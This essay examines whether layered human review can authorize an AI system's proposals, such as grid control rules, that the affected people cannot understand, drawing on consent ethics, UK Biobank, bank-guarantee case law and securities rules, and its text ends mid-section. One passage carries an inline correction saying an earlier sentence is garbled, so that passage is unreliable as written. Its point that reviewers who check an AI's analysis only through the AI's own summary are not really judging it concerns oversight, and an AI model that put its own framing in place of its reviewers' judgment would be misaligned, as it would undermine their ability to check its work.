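# Authorization through trusted intermediaries who understand what principals cannot

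## What it means to authorize through an intermediary

People often permit things they cannot evaluate, relying on someone else's judgment. A patient agrees to an operation on a surgeon's word, a volunteer joins a drug trial after an ethics committee has approved it, and passengers board aircraft whose safety rules almost none of them could check. Bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and research, have written about consent at length since the 1970s, and their work is a good starting point for working out when such reliance produces real permission. The question also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system can support a proposal with more analysis than any person could read.

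Sheehan (2011), in *Broad consent is informed consent*, gave a small example that shows most of what authorizing through an intermediary involves. Sheehan, an ethicist at Oxford, was writing to the medical journal *BMJ* about biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for later research. To show that people can give informed consent to studies whose details they do not know, Sheehan described a diner who is running late and asks a companion to order: "You decide for me. I don't eat seafood or sprouts." Sheehan argued that this is a properly informed decision. The diner's information is about the companion rather than the dish.

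In Sheehan's example, the latecomer gives the decision itself to the friend, so the dish that arrives has the latecomer's permission even though the latecomer never had a view about it. This differs from permitting a particular act, as when the friend calls to say that there is a mushroom risotto and the latecomer says yes, knowing roughly what it is. It also differs from taking advice, as when the latecomer asks what is good and picks the risotto. The friend has then influenced the choice, but the latecomer made it and could have picked the lamb.

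If the friend orders a dull pasta, the latecomer has no grievance, though they may regret asking that friend. If the friend orders prawns, the friend has gone beyond the terms, and the latecomer can fairly send them back. If a restaurant critic at the next table overhears the call and orders for the latecomer, the latecomer has not authorized that order, even if the meal is superb.

The latecomer is the *principal*, the person or group whose permission an action requires because it affects them or because someone does it in their name. The friend is the *intermediary*, a person or body that evaluates an action on a principal's behalf because the principal cannot. *Authorization* is an act that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the principal. An intermediary's favorable verdict is an *approval*, which may or may not amount to authorization. The critic can approve of the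 sea bass but cannot authorize it, because being good at deciding does not give the critic *standing*, the right to decide for someone else.

### Authorization and approval

A surgeon who cuts open a competent patient commits an assault unless the patient has given valid consent. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) explain this effect of consent as the waiver of a right, in which the patient gives up a claim against being cut, but only by this surgeon and only for these cuts.

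Merely going along with something does not produce that change. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes assent from authorization with the example of John, a patient who accepts a treatment plan because his doctor has ordered it. John submits, much as a child submits to a spanking at school, without using any authority of his own. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorizes an action must take on some responsibility for it and transfer to someone else the authority to carry it out, and must understand and intend both. The authorization can cover one carefully described procedure or whatever falls within general guidelines. Faden and Beauchamp even allow that a patient could, in an unusual case, authorize a physician to make every treatment decision.

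They also describe the authorizer as drawing on "whatever right, power, or control he or she possesses," which limits what can be delegated. The latecomer can let the friend choose the latecomer's dinner, but not dinner for the rest of the table. When an action affects thousands of people, someone has to explain how an intermediary came to hold a right that belonged to each of them.

Research ethics separates approval from authorization. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) is the federal health department's copy of the US rules for research on people. Under these rules, approval by an institutional review board (the American name for an ethics committee) means that the board has reviewed a study and that the study may go ahead at an institution within set limits. One condition for approval is that the investigators will seek informed consent, as far as the rules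 require it, from each volunteer or a representative legally entitled to consent for them. So investigators ordinarily still need consent after the board approves a study. The institution's officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has not, and their permission does not replace the volunteer's consent either.

Legal validity also differs from authorization, and is at best evidence of it. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who donates a kidney to her badly injured twin after long discussion with doctors and friends, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Carol has authorized the operation in every sense that matters to her self-government, but her consent is legally ineffective. A hospital can also follow the correct procedure and collect a signature from a patient who, like John, has authorized nothing.

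Standing raises its own difficulty, most clearly when the principal cannot speak. *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* distinguishes the question of who should decide for an incompetent patient from the related question of what principles should guide that person. DeGrazia and Millum give a reason to keep them separate. A person exercises a right by filling in an advance directive, a document that sets out treatment wishes for a time when they can no longer decide, but only expresses a preference by remarking over dinner that they would never want to live on a machine. A relative who predicts the patient's choice, even with perfect accuracy, does not exercise the patient's right by doing so. By the same reasoning, an expert who correctly forecasts that the public would agree to something does not yet have the public's agreement.

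### Why consent normally asks for information

Permission can pass through a friend who orders dinner, yet medicine insists on explaining procedures to patients, and there is less agreement about why than one might expect. *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics* notes that the literature has no canonical account of why consent must be informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out seven candidate rationales and finds problems with each. Three of them bear most directly on information. One is that patients usually know their own good better than a doctor does and care about it more, so informing them protects them. Another is that a choice made without knowing what one is choosing is a poor example of self-government. The third is that a duty to disclose makes it harder for doctors and researchers to deceive or exploit people.

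These reasons support different requirements. Faden and Beauchamp require the person who consents to have substantial understanding. DeGrazia and Millum think this is too demanding. In their example, Diego lets a friend "crack" his neck, the friend innocently twists too far, and Diego wakes up stiff. His consent was foolish but valid. If an osteopath had instead proposed the same twist, knowing it was unsafe but not saying so, most people would call Diego's consent invalid, although he understood exactly as much as before. The difference is that the osteopath used her knowledge to control his decision. DeGrazia and Millum therefore treat disclosure as a duty not to control people's decisions by withholding what they would reasonably expect to hear. Valid consent then requires people to understand only that they are consenting, how they signal it, and what the other party may now do.

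"Whatever you pick, except seafood and sprouts" seems to meet that standard, which supports delegation. But the neck example creates a problem when applied to intermediaries. If the duty is only to share what one knows, a reviewer who knows little has little to share, and permission becomes easier to get the less anyone has understood. Diego could accept his friend's ignorance because he was not relying on the friend to know about necks. A principal who gives someone the job of judging does rely on that person's knowledge, so an intermediary has to examine the options as well as be honest.

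Some actions can't be adequately explained, even by an honest explainer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions risks too complicated to convey, experiences that nobody can grasp before having them, and consent forms that list so many serious risks that their length makes them hard to understand. It also discusses studies of anonymized health records, where the main danger is a data breach. Few patients could assess that danger reliably, so asking for their consent may do little to protect them. Better legal and technical safeguards would protect them more, with a democratic decision about any remaining risk.

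Philosophers have tried to defend individual consent in such cases. Some hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, whether or not the person takes it. Others hold that consent stays valid if people know how poorly they understand and either suspend judgment or prefer to go ahead anyway. Both proposals leave the decision with the patient. The alternative is to move it to someone who does understand, but there is disagreement about what the patient has then permitted. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their bioethics textbook, Beauchamp and Childress consider a person who signs a consent form without reading it. They write that, depending on the context, this may be an act of trust that authorizes the physician to proceed. But they deny that it authorizes the procedure, because the signer lacks material information about it.

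I don't think that contradicts Sheehan as flatly as it appears to. Sheehan holds that the latecomer's permission extends to the dish the friend chooses, but much of the dispute depends on what the signer took the signature to mean.

*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. That paragraph should read as follows.)*

That seems to directly contradict Sheehan, who holds that the latecomer's permission extends to whatever dish the friend chooses. Much of the dispute depends on what the signer took the signature to mean. The latecomer said "you decide" and set limits. Someone who signs a form unread may have meant the same, or may only have wanted to finish the paperwork.

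### The grid case

Suppose a company runs a region's electricity grid, and an AI system proposes new control rules for it. The rules determine how much power each station supplies, when a line disconnects to prevent damage, and which districts lose power first in a shortage. The AI supports the proposal with an analysis too long for anyone to read. The company's engineers examine parts of the analysis and run tests, a safety panel reviews the engineers' findings, and a public regulator reviews the panel's report and allows the rules to take effect. This is *layered review*, in which several reviewers or bodies must each approve an action, and each relies partly on the ones before it.

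The residents of the region are the principals. They get a steadier power supply if the analysis is sound and blackouts if it is wrong. A blackout is serious for a resident on a home ventilator.

The residents are worse off than the latecomer. They did not pick the engineers or the panel, and nobody in the chain understands everything being approved. A resident also cannot reject the result, since everyone in the region draws on the same grid. Asking each of them to sign a form would not help much. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* argues that when a government introduces an AI system in public services and keeps no alternative running, consent to it is in practice meaningless, and gaps in knowledge weaken it further.

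People do not ordinarily expect such signatures anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that few people think a change to traffic regulations requires every citizen's consent, even when it affects accident rates on a large scale. Perhaps citizens have already given public bodies the job of deciding such things. Or perhaps individual permission was never needed, in which case there is no reason to look for the residents' authorization. The case of the ventilator user makes the second explanation hard to accept without some account of who may impose the risk.

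The argument that the regulator's decision could carry the residents' authorization has five premises:

1. People can permit an action by giving another person or body the job of judging it.
2. The intermediary holds that job from the people affected, or from a body entitled to act for them.
3. Those people have good reason to trust the intermediary.
4. Where no reviewer grasps the whole action, the layers of review still preserve the understanding that the decision needs.
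5. When the action comes from an AI, the reviewers' judgment of it remains their own.

Therefore, layered human review can authorize AI actions that lie beyond lay comprehension.

The restaurant example supports premise 1, though only for a cheap and reversible choice made by a friend. The critic at the next table shows why premise 2 is needed, and a friend who likes practical jokes would show why premise 3 is needed.

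Premise 4 is harder to picture. Suppose the friend asks the waiter for a curry without seafood. The waiter knows the menu and sees no seafood listed in the curry. The cook knows that the paste contains shrimp but hasn't heard about the latecomer. Everyone does their part competently, but the latecomer still gets shrimp because no one combined what the three of them knew. Engineers who each check one part of a grid analysis can fail in the same way.

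An example for premise 5 is a friend who orders whatever the restaurant's recommendation card lists. The latecomer asked for the friend's judgment and got the restaurant's. The residents are in a similar position if the engineers check the AI's analysis by reading the AI's summary of it, no matter how many people then sign off.

Some premises matter more broadly than others. If premise 1 is false, no intermediary can authorize anything by judging it for someone else, which would be a problem well beyond AI. If premise 5 is false, human review of human proposals is unaffected. Premise 4 matters only where no single reviewer can understand the whole proposal. The conclusion is only about what is possible, so one workable arrangement is enough to establish it, but a regulator who wants to rely on it must still show that the premises hold for the rules in question.

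The conclusion also has limits. DeGrazia and Millum separate valid consent from a good choice, and residents could likewise authorize control rules that turn out to be a mistake. An intermediary also cannot receive a permission that the principals could not give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some rights may be impossible to waive, such as the right to leave a clinical trial, and calls the question of which decisions patients may delegate "complex and under-explored."

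## Consent that rests on trust in someone else's judgment

Medical research is a harder test of the first premise than ordering dinner, because volunteers may be risking their health. Many agree to a study because they trust the doctor or hospital running it, and they pay little attention to what the study involves. This is *trust-based consent*, which is based on trust in a person or institution rather than on information about the action itself.

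### Volunteers who do not read the form

For *Informeret samtykke i kliniske forsøg*, Wadmann (2013) followed a drug trial at four Danish research clinics for about a year. The patients had diabetes and heart disease, and a quarter of the Danish participants were in at least their fourth trial. One participant told Wadmann that he had hardly read the information sheet and was happy as long as he got in. Staff struggled to get some patients to look at the sheet. The patients cared about how many visits the trial required, whether it involved surgery and whether they could get help with transport. They regarded the trial's design and funding as technical matters that were not theirs to judge.

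Wadmann formally interviewed only seven participants and concentrated on the experienced ones, so the study can't show how common this attitude is. But Wadmann cites a 2010 Spanish survey of 140 people in 40 trials, in which Hereu and colleagues found something similar. About a quarter of those who remembered receiving the written information had not read it. Fewer than half knew that the treatment could cause side effects, although 88% remembered that they could leave the trial.

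In *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, Segerdahl summarizes and answers a 2017 *Bioethics* article in which Kongsholm and Kappel defend this kind of consent. Kongsholm and Kappel start from the idea that consent is supposed to protect autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation. They argue that trust-based consent isn't morally inferior to consent based on information, because it supports all four values equally well.

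Their conclusion is easiest to accept where autonomy is concerned. A patient who knows she can't judge a trial's design and picks a clinic she has reason to rely on is still running her own life. Pages of statistics she can't follow would not give her more control over it.

Whether consent is voluntary depends on whether the person could have refused, which has little to do with how well informed she is. An employee can understand a study perfectly and still join it because her boss is watching. Wadmann's patients felt dependent on the health system, and the trial gave them time and attention that ordinary clinics had not. One recalled being "patient number 97 or something" at his old outpatient clinic. Someone in that position may sincerely trust the staff and still find it hard to turn down the next trial they offer.

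A dishonest researcher can manipulate or exploit patients by abusing their trust, but also by choosing which facts to stress when informing them. A patient who relies on an information leaflet is still trusting whoever wrote it, and Segerdahl observes that people would hardly believe the information if they did not trust the researcher. Segerdahl therefore prefers to describe trust and information as two dimensions of consent rather than treat trust-based consent as a separate kind.

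Matthew Cote, a physician who replied to Segerdahl's post, had a more serious worry. Patients trust their doctors because they believe the doctors are trying to do what is best for them. In a trial, a doctor can't honestly promise that, because nobody yet knows whether the new treatment is better than the old one, and the doctor also needs volunteers. Cote concluded that trust alone can't support consent to most research, although biobanks, where taking part adds little risk, may need to explain less.

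Cote's worry limits trust-based consent without defeating it. People trust someone *to do* something. A patient who trusts her doctor to look after her diabetes has not thereby trusted the doctor to choose experiments for her, and her permission covers only the job she had in mind. Wadmann's patients may have confused these two kinds of trust. Wadmann warns that close relationships with staff can make patients less critical about which trials they join and less aware of the risks.

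### Public trust is not permission

Some bioethicists hold that trust also depends on consent, and that doctors should seek informed consent because people would otherwise stop trusting medicine. Eyal, in *Using informed consent to save trust*, sets out this argument in four steps. People need to trust doctors and medical institutions, or they will not seek care, follow advice or join research. So it is usually wrong to endanger that trust. Coercion, deception and other breaches of informed consent endanger it. Therefore the usual requirements of informed consent are justified.

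If preserving trust were the only reason for consent requirements, an intermediary whom everyone already trusted could ignore them as long as nobody found out. Eyal imagines a nurse who slips a beneficial drug into the drip of a sleeping patient who has refused it. Nobody outside the medical team will know, so public trust is safe, but most people would think the nurse had wronged the patient. Eyal adds that some patients already trust doctors too much, and that full disclosure can lower trust, as when a surgeon admits to standing to get rich from an experimental operation. Eyal concludes that either the argument or common moral intuitions about consent must change.

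The nurse example shows that an intermediary can violate someone's terms without losing any trust, so a poll showing that the public trusts a regulator is not evidence that the regulator has stayed within its permission.

### Agreeing to who decides

Biobanks have made trust-based consent a standing arrangement. Under *broad consent*, donors agree to a range of future uses when they join, and a specified type of body later approves each use. Generation Scotland, a biobank with more than 30,000 volunteers, works this way. According to *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, its access committee reviews every application and must ensure that the project fits the consent volunteers gave.

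The practical case for broad consent is strong. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) point out in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* that researchers may use stored samples in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, for decades, and that most of those projects are not yet planned when donors sign up. Asking every donor about every project would use up money meant for research. Donors would tire of the requests or agree without thinking, and gaps left by those who didn't answer could bias the results.

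But convenience doesn't make consent valid. Sheehan's dinner example was meant to justify the consent by showing that the donor, like the latecomer, can be properly informed about who will decide and how. Boyd similarly describes broad consent as consent for governance. On this view, donors agree to a set of rules and to the people who apply them, and they can find out about both in advance.

The philosopher Árnason objected that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. Someone who agrees to a single study of one gene knows roughly what will happen to their blood. Someone who agrees to cancer research knows less, and someone who agrees to "health research" knows less still.

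One reply is that all consent is general to some extent. Manson (2019), in *The ethics of biobanking*, notes that even volunteers for an ordinary study agree to types of action by people in certain roles, and nobody asks them again when a new researcher joins the team. Broad consent also restricts uses and users, which is why Manson contrasts it with "blanket" consent to anything. Generality alone therefore can't be the problem, but this leaves open how much generality is too much.

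Mikkelsen and colleagues have a better reply, based on what donors need to know. Once the biobank has the sample, the physical risk is minimal. The main remaining risks are leaks of private data and research that conflicts with the donor's values. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that the likelihood of these harms depends more on how the biobank is run than on the details of any one project. If so, a donor learns more about the risk by reading the biobank's security and access rules than by reading a hundred study summaries.

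That seems right about leaks, but less so about values. A donor who objects to military research needs to know whether the biobank allows it, and can't learn that from a description of the committee's procedures. Árnason's objection still partly holds here, and a biobank can meet it only by specifying which kinds of research it will and won't support.

Other models try to give donors more control. Dynamic consent lets them follow projects and change their choices on a website. Tiered consent lets them choose among categories, such as public or private research, and meta-consent lets them decide which categories they want to be asked about. Mikkelsen and colleagues think that tiered consent and meta-consent are demanding for donors, who must design their own permissions, and that real projects rarely fit the categories neatly. They prefer broad consent that is also "deep," meaning it comes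 with strong ethical review and continuing communication with donors.

Another objection to broad consent is that donors give up their right to control their samples. Manson accepts that donors have this right but denies that broad consent violates it. A woman who lends her camera on the condition that it isn't used in the rain controls what the borrower may do with it, even though she can't order the borrower to take pictures. In the same way, a donor who agrees to some uses of a sample and not others controls what a biobank may do with it, even though the donor can't order the biobank to study a particular disease.

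Among the studies Manson cites, Simon and colleagues found that biobank participants were generally very favorable toward broad consent but worried about having little say over the research. Goodson and Vernon found that a relatively large number of people wanted some continuing control over donated tissue. Manson points out that wanting control does not give participants a right to it, just as wanting a free laptop would not entitle them to one.

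### Stored tissue at UK Biobank

UK Biobank recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. Each gave samples, answered questions and signed a form that included the words "I give permission for access to my medical and other health-related records." Some participants had also had biopsies or operations, and hospital laboratories kept pieces of their tissue. About 15 years later, UK Biobank wanted to know whether the permission covered that tissue.

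*The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) recounts that UK Biobank consulted the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates human tissue, and gave it a survey of UK Biobank participants. About half had not realized that their medical records might include tissue samples. The regulator held that consent should be a positive act and that participants should not be surprised by how researchers use their contributions. Because the consent form did not mention stored tissue, the regulator thought that UK Biobank might need to ask participants for consent again.

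Thompson and colleagues, working for UK Biobank's ethics advisory committee, then held 12 focus groups with 94 participants between November 2022 and August 2023. Many had never thought about whether hospitals kept their tissue, and some had forgotten agreeing to share their records. They still supported the use of the tissue and did not want UK Biobank to ask for new consent. They thought asking would waste money, and that people would get bored and agree without thinking. They also said they lacked the knowledge to judge research projects, and that UK Biobank had the expertise and procedures to do it for them. One was happy to allow access as long as an ethics committee reviewed the purpose, and contrasted this with "blind trust."

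Thompson and colleagues conclude that participants see consent as the "opening act" of a continuing relationship, and that UK Biobank should worry less about the wording of old forms and more about maintaining that relationship.

The focus groups are better evidence than a forecast of what people would agree to, because the participants had already given permission and their understanding of it is relevant to what it covers. If people who signed the form thought they were sharing everything in their medical records, that is a reason to read the form that way.

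However, the 94 had volunteered for the discussions, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers were probably among the more engaged members of the biobank. Ninety were white. A UK Biobank employee attended every session to answer questions afterward, which may have discouraged criticism. And a small group of enthusiasts can't waive objections on behalf of everyone else who signed. The study makes a good case that the original permission covered stored tissue, but it doesn't show that wording is unimportant.

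### When the intermediary goes further than expected

*Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) shows why the wording still matters. The consent form allowed "health-related research," and UK Biobank's leaflets gave companies looking for new treatments as an example of commercial use. UK Biobank also gave access to insurance companies and to firms that sell genetic tests to the public. Its leaflet had promised that insurers would not receive any individual's information. People seem to have taken this to mean that insurers would get no data at all, but it ruled out only data about identifiable individuals. The insurers' access caused a public outcry when it came to light.

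UK Biobank replied that participants had agreed to health research in the public interest by approved researchers from all types of organizations, and that research on disease risk qualifies regardless of who does it. Barn answers that insurers have an interest in using genetic risk to set prices or deny coverage, which may not be in the public interest. Even if UK Biobank is right that such research qualifies, its examples were misleading about what "health-related" would include. This is harder to excuse because people had specifically raised concerns about research by insurers when UK Biobank consulted on its rules.

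Barn also describes a researcher who used the data to study the genetics of height, cognitive ability and other traits, and later co-founded a company that screens embryos. Another company, which got access to the data in 2023, has reportedly claimed that it can help parents choose among embryos for a gain of more than six IQ points. Barn says such uses arguably break the terms of consent. This is harder to establish than the complaint about insurers, because a biobank can decide who uses its data but has much less control over what people do with the findings. Still, a donor who would object to embryo selection has reason to want to know about these uses.

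In April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese shopping site. The oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026) linked three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, people not registered on the project had apparently used a colleague's account. The data did not include names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought it. UK Biobank prohibited researchers from taking out data on individual participants, but it had no system for checking what they downloaded as "results."

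UK Biobank said it knew of no participant who had been identified from its research data without the participant's help. Rocher and Morley had argued in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (2026) that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification and that UK Biobank had played down the problem. Their paper followed earlier leaks and was published on the day the warning arrived.

One focus-group participant had cited the lack of any scandal as a reason to believe that UK Biobank's protections worked. That reason was now gone, yet few people left. By May 22, 276 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, fewer than one in 1,500. This may mean that most participants still trusted it. But some may not have read the letter, and others may have seen little point in leaving once the data was out.

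### Four limits on the blank check

If broad consent is consent to who decides and how, it needs limits that the person deciding can't change. UK Biobank's troubles suggest four such limits.

Donors need to be told the scope of their consent in words that mean the same to them as to the biobank. Barn draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that people always consent to an action under some description. If the description misleads them, their consent doesn't cover what the other party does. Vague or inconsistent forms also cause problems for researchers. Grady, Eckstein and colleagues report in *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples* that the variety of consents in use has caused confusion about which research they allow, so some research is needlessly constrained and some goes ahead without consent. A biobank could avoid much of this by giving controversial examples, such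 as insurers, alongside appealing ones, such as cancer drugs.

Excluding certain uses of samples is like saying "no seafood or sprouts" when someone else chooses your meal. Exclusions matter most to people with moral objections, because even a careful committee may not share those objections. A biobank can set exclusions itself and also let donors add their own. UK Biobank, for instance, once said it was "virtually impossible" that research by the tobacco industry would qualify. Segerdahl describes a proposal by Sanchini and colleagues in which the biobank explains why it can't name future projects and tells donors that they may restrict the use of their samples.

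Donors also need to be told when the arrangement changes, and a new reviewer warrants notice as much as a new kind of research does. If the friend at the restaurant had to leave and handed the menu to a stranger, the latecomer would want to know, even if the stranger ordered the same dish. UK Biobank began with an independent ethics and governance council and later replaced it with an in-house advisory committee. Under consent for governance, that changes what people agreed to. Donors need to know about new risks too. The 2026 report warns that AI models trained on participants' data might reproduce it, which hardly anyone signing up in 2006 could have considered.

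People also have to be notified early enough for the notice to be useful. The sale listings came to light on April 14. UK Biobank posted a statement to participants on April 23, alongside a government announcement, and sent emails and letters between April 28 and May 7. Its oversight committee concluded that this had taken too long.

Notifying donors is useful because those who dislike the news can withdraw. But withdrawal affects only future use. Barn observes that participants can't pull their data out of finished studies, and that people who lose mental capacity can no longer withdraw. Copies are also a problem. UK Biobank found that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting data that they were no longer entitled to keep. These limits don't invalidate the original consent if people know about them when they sign, just as a patient's consent to an operation can be valid even though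 the operation can't be undone. But the scope and exclusions have to be right from the start, because withdrawing later can't fully repair a mistake.

Within these limits, the first premise applies beyond the dinner example. People can permit uses of their bodies and records that they could not evaluate, by agreeing to who will evaluate those uses and on what terms. But the residents in the grid case never signed anything, so if the regulator has their permission, it must have come through some body entitled to act for them.

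## What the law asks of advisers who explain, vouch or decide

The first premise is that people can give someone else the job of judging an action for them. That job can take several forms. Suppose the menu at the latecomer's restaurant is in Hungarian. A friend who translates it is an *explainer*, who gets the principal to understand the choice. A friend who questions the waiter and reports that the goulash contains no seafood is a *voucher*, who evaluates an option but leaves the choice to the principal. A friend who orders for the latecomer is a *decider*, who chooses in the principal's place.

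If an adviser explains something badly, the principal may at least notice that they are still confused. A principal who relies on an adviser to vouch for something may be pleased with worthless advice, because they can't tell it from good advice. An adviser who decides for the principal can make a mistake that the principal never hears about. Judges and regulators have dealt with all of these failures. Their rules don't settle when an approval is a genuine authorization, but they are good evidence of which safeguards each job needs.

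### A guarantee and the solicitor who explains it

British banks often lend to small businesses with the owner's home as security. If the owner's wife owns part of the house, she has to agree, and she may lose her home if the business fails. The House of Lords, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided eight appeals about such loans together. In seven, a bank was trying to enforce its claim on the house, and the wife argued that she had signed under her husband's undue influence, meaning he had pressured her improperly or abused her trust. In the eighth, a wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

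Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, because the bank can't find out what the couple say to each other at home. The same rule applies when a husband guarantees his wife's debts, and to unmarried couples if the bank knows of the relationship. The bank could explain the risk to the wife itself, but banks disliked doing so because customers who defaulted often claimed that a branch manager had promised them something. Banks preferred a letter from a solicitor confirming that he had explained the documents, and the Lords accepted this on several conditions.

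The bank must write to the wife directly, ask her to name a solicitor, and tell her that the solicitor's letter confirming his advice is meant to stop her from later disputing that the guarantee binds her. It must also send the solicitor the figures, including the husband's current debts and the terms of the new loan, and pass on any suspicion that the husband has misled her. The solicitor must meet her face to face, without her husband, and tell her in plain language that she could lose her home and go bankrupt. He must explain how much she would owe and warn her that the bank might lend her husband more without asking her. He must also tell her that the choice is hers alone, and ask whether she wants to go ahead or have him negotiate better terms. If the bank withholds information he needs, he should refuse to send the letter.

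The solicitor does not have to approve of the guarantee. The Court of Appeal had wanted him to satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her otherwise. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far. He cited a judge who wrote in 1911 that he did not think "independent and competent advice means independent and competent approval." A wife may enter a financially unwise guarantee for reasons of her own, and the solicitor should withdraw only if someone is very obviously doing her a grievous wrong.

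The solicitor explains the transaction but has no power to veto it, so the decision remains the wife's. But Lord Nicholls acknowledged that a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under someone else's influence. Even a good explanation does little for a wife who is afraid to refuse, though the meeting gives her some time alone with someone who tells her she can.

The wives' lawyers argued that even the explaining was often a charade, and that the banks knew it. Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals, so he set out the minimum that a solicitor's advice should cover. He still allowed one solicitor to advise both husband and wife, mainly because a second would cost more and some wives would prefer a solicitor they knew. He also held that if the solicitor advises the wife badly, the guarantee normally stands and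 she must sue the solicitor. The bank loses this protection only if it knew, or should have realized, that she had not received proper advice. This divides losses sensibly between a bank and a solicitor, but a guarantee can still bind a wife who never understood what she was permitting.

A bank that skips the steps altogether is in a worse position, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had remortgaged their home for £384,000, of which £39,500 was to pay off his car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that she had acted under his undue influence. The Supreme Court disagreed with three lower courts, which had treated the loan as ordinary joint borrowing, for which a bank need take no precautions. If more than a trivial part of a loan pays off one partner's debts, the bank must follow the *Etridge* steps,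 and if it doesn't, the other partner can set the transaction aside.

The Court of Appeal had preferred to look at each loan as a whole and ask whose purposes it served. The Supreme Court wanted a test that a bank could apply from the face of the transaction, without estimating the risk of undue influence in each case. A fixed trigger also prevents the party seeking permission from judging whether the other party needs an explanation.

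### Buying shares on someone else's judgment

US securities law provides for buyers facing choices that would take years of training to explain. A company that offers shares normally has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The eCFR's *Exemption for limited offers and sales without regard to dollar amount*, the government's online text of Rule 506, sets out the conditions for one common exception. Part (b) lets a company sell unregistered shares to any number of "accredited" investors and up to 35 other people in a 90-day period.

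Most accredited individuals qualify through wealth or income, for example by having more than $1 million apart from their home. The company doesn't have to ask whether they understand the investment. Each non-accredited buyer must be able to evaluate its merits and risks, "either alone or with his purchaser representative(s)." So a retired bus driver who can't read a balance sheet may buy the shares if a suitable person evaluates them with her.

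The eCFR's *Regulation D* contains the four tests for a purchaser representative, in Rule 501(i):

- The representative must know enough about finance and business to evaluate the investment, either alone or together with the buyer or other representatives.
- The representative can't be a director, officer, employee or affiliate of the company selling the shares, or own 10% or more of any class of its shares. There is an exception for representing a close relative.
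- The buyer must acknowledge in writing, during the transaction, that this person is representing her in evaluating it.
- The representative must tell the buyer in writing, a reasonable time before the sale, about any material relationship with the company in the past two years or in prospect, and about any resulting pay.

None of these tests requires the buyer to understand the investment. She needs to know who is evaluating it for her and who is paying that person, which a lay person can usually understand. She can't easily judge the representative's competence, but the company must reasonably believe that the representative is competent or risk losing the exemption.

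The written acknowledgment has to name the particular investment, so a client can't sign one form covering all future private offerings. Biobank donors do roughly that when they give broad consent, but the difference seems reasonable. A representative who is independent of one company may be in business with the next, and a client who signed once for everything would not know what conflicts of interest her representative had in later deals.

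Disclosing a conflict of interest does not end the representative's duty to act in the buyer's interest. This protects the buyer, who may know that her representative earns a commission but still can't tell how far it has affected his advice. If disclosure ended the duty, the representative could leave the conflict for the buyer to deal with, when she is least able to do so.

The exception for relatives is harder to defend. A director may represent her own cousin, presumably because the regulators expected family loyalty to protect him. That loyalty seems less reliable if the director's company is short of money.

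The tests also concern what the representative is capable of evaluating. Neither rule requires the representative to write an evaluation or recommend the purchase, so a well-qualified person could skim the documents and still meet all four tests. Where several representatives qualify on their combined knowledge, the rules don't require them to confer, so the waiter and the cook in the shrimp curry example could have qualified together.

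### An expert for the works council

The residents in the grid case are more like employees whose company is installing new software than like the bus driver. They can't each choose a representative, and the decision will apply to all of them. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to deal with the employer on their behalf, though its members are not usually AI specialists.

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (Federal Ministry of Justice translation) requires an employer to inform the works council in due time about plans to use AI in working procedures, and to consult it about the effects on employees. The employer also needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance, and if they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains that the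 council's rights over an AI system therefore depend on what the system does and how the employer means to use it.

Section 80(3) lets the council call on an expert as far as its duties require, so whether it needs one can be disputed. A 2021 amendment, described in the law firm FGvW's *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights*, added AI to the Act. The law now treats an expert as necessary when a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The CHRO Association's *German AI Works Toolkit*, written for employers, notes that the employer pays for the expert.

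The council must still make a more detailed agreement with the employer before it brings the expert in. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act does not define "artificial intelligence," so the two sides can argue about whether a particular program counts.

In this arrangement the expert vouches and the council acts for the employees. A written agreement between the council and the employer applies directly to everyone in the workplace, and employees can't give up their rights under it without the council's consent. The council can claim to act for employees because they elect it, and the expert adds knowledge that the council lacks.

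But section 80(3), which ensures that the council can get an expert, has nothing like the four tests for a purchaser representative. It sets no standard for the expert's competence and does not require the expert to disclose business ties, although an AI consultant may well hope to work for the employer later. The council therefore has to make sure that the expert is a good one. The expert must keep the employer's trade secrets, so employees may never learn why their council agreed to a system.

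Even so, a regulator or citizens' panel could copy its main feature. A lay body judging an AI system would get help automatically, without first having to prove to the other side that it lacks the expertise.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Prescription drugs are a contested case. *Perez v. Wyeth and Direct-to-Consumer Ads* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2005) describes the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which a drug maker that has adequately warned prescribing doctors about side effects is not liable for failing to warn patients. Reed Smith's *The Learned Intermediary Rule*, a law firm's defense of the doctrine, reports some support for it in all 50 states, including a statute or decisions by the state's highest court in 37 of them.

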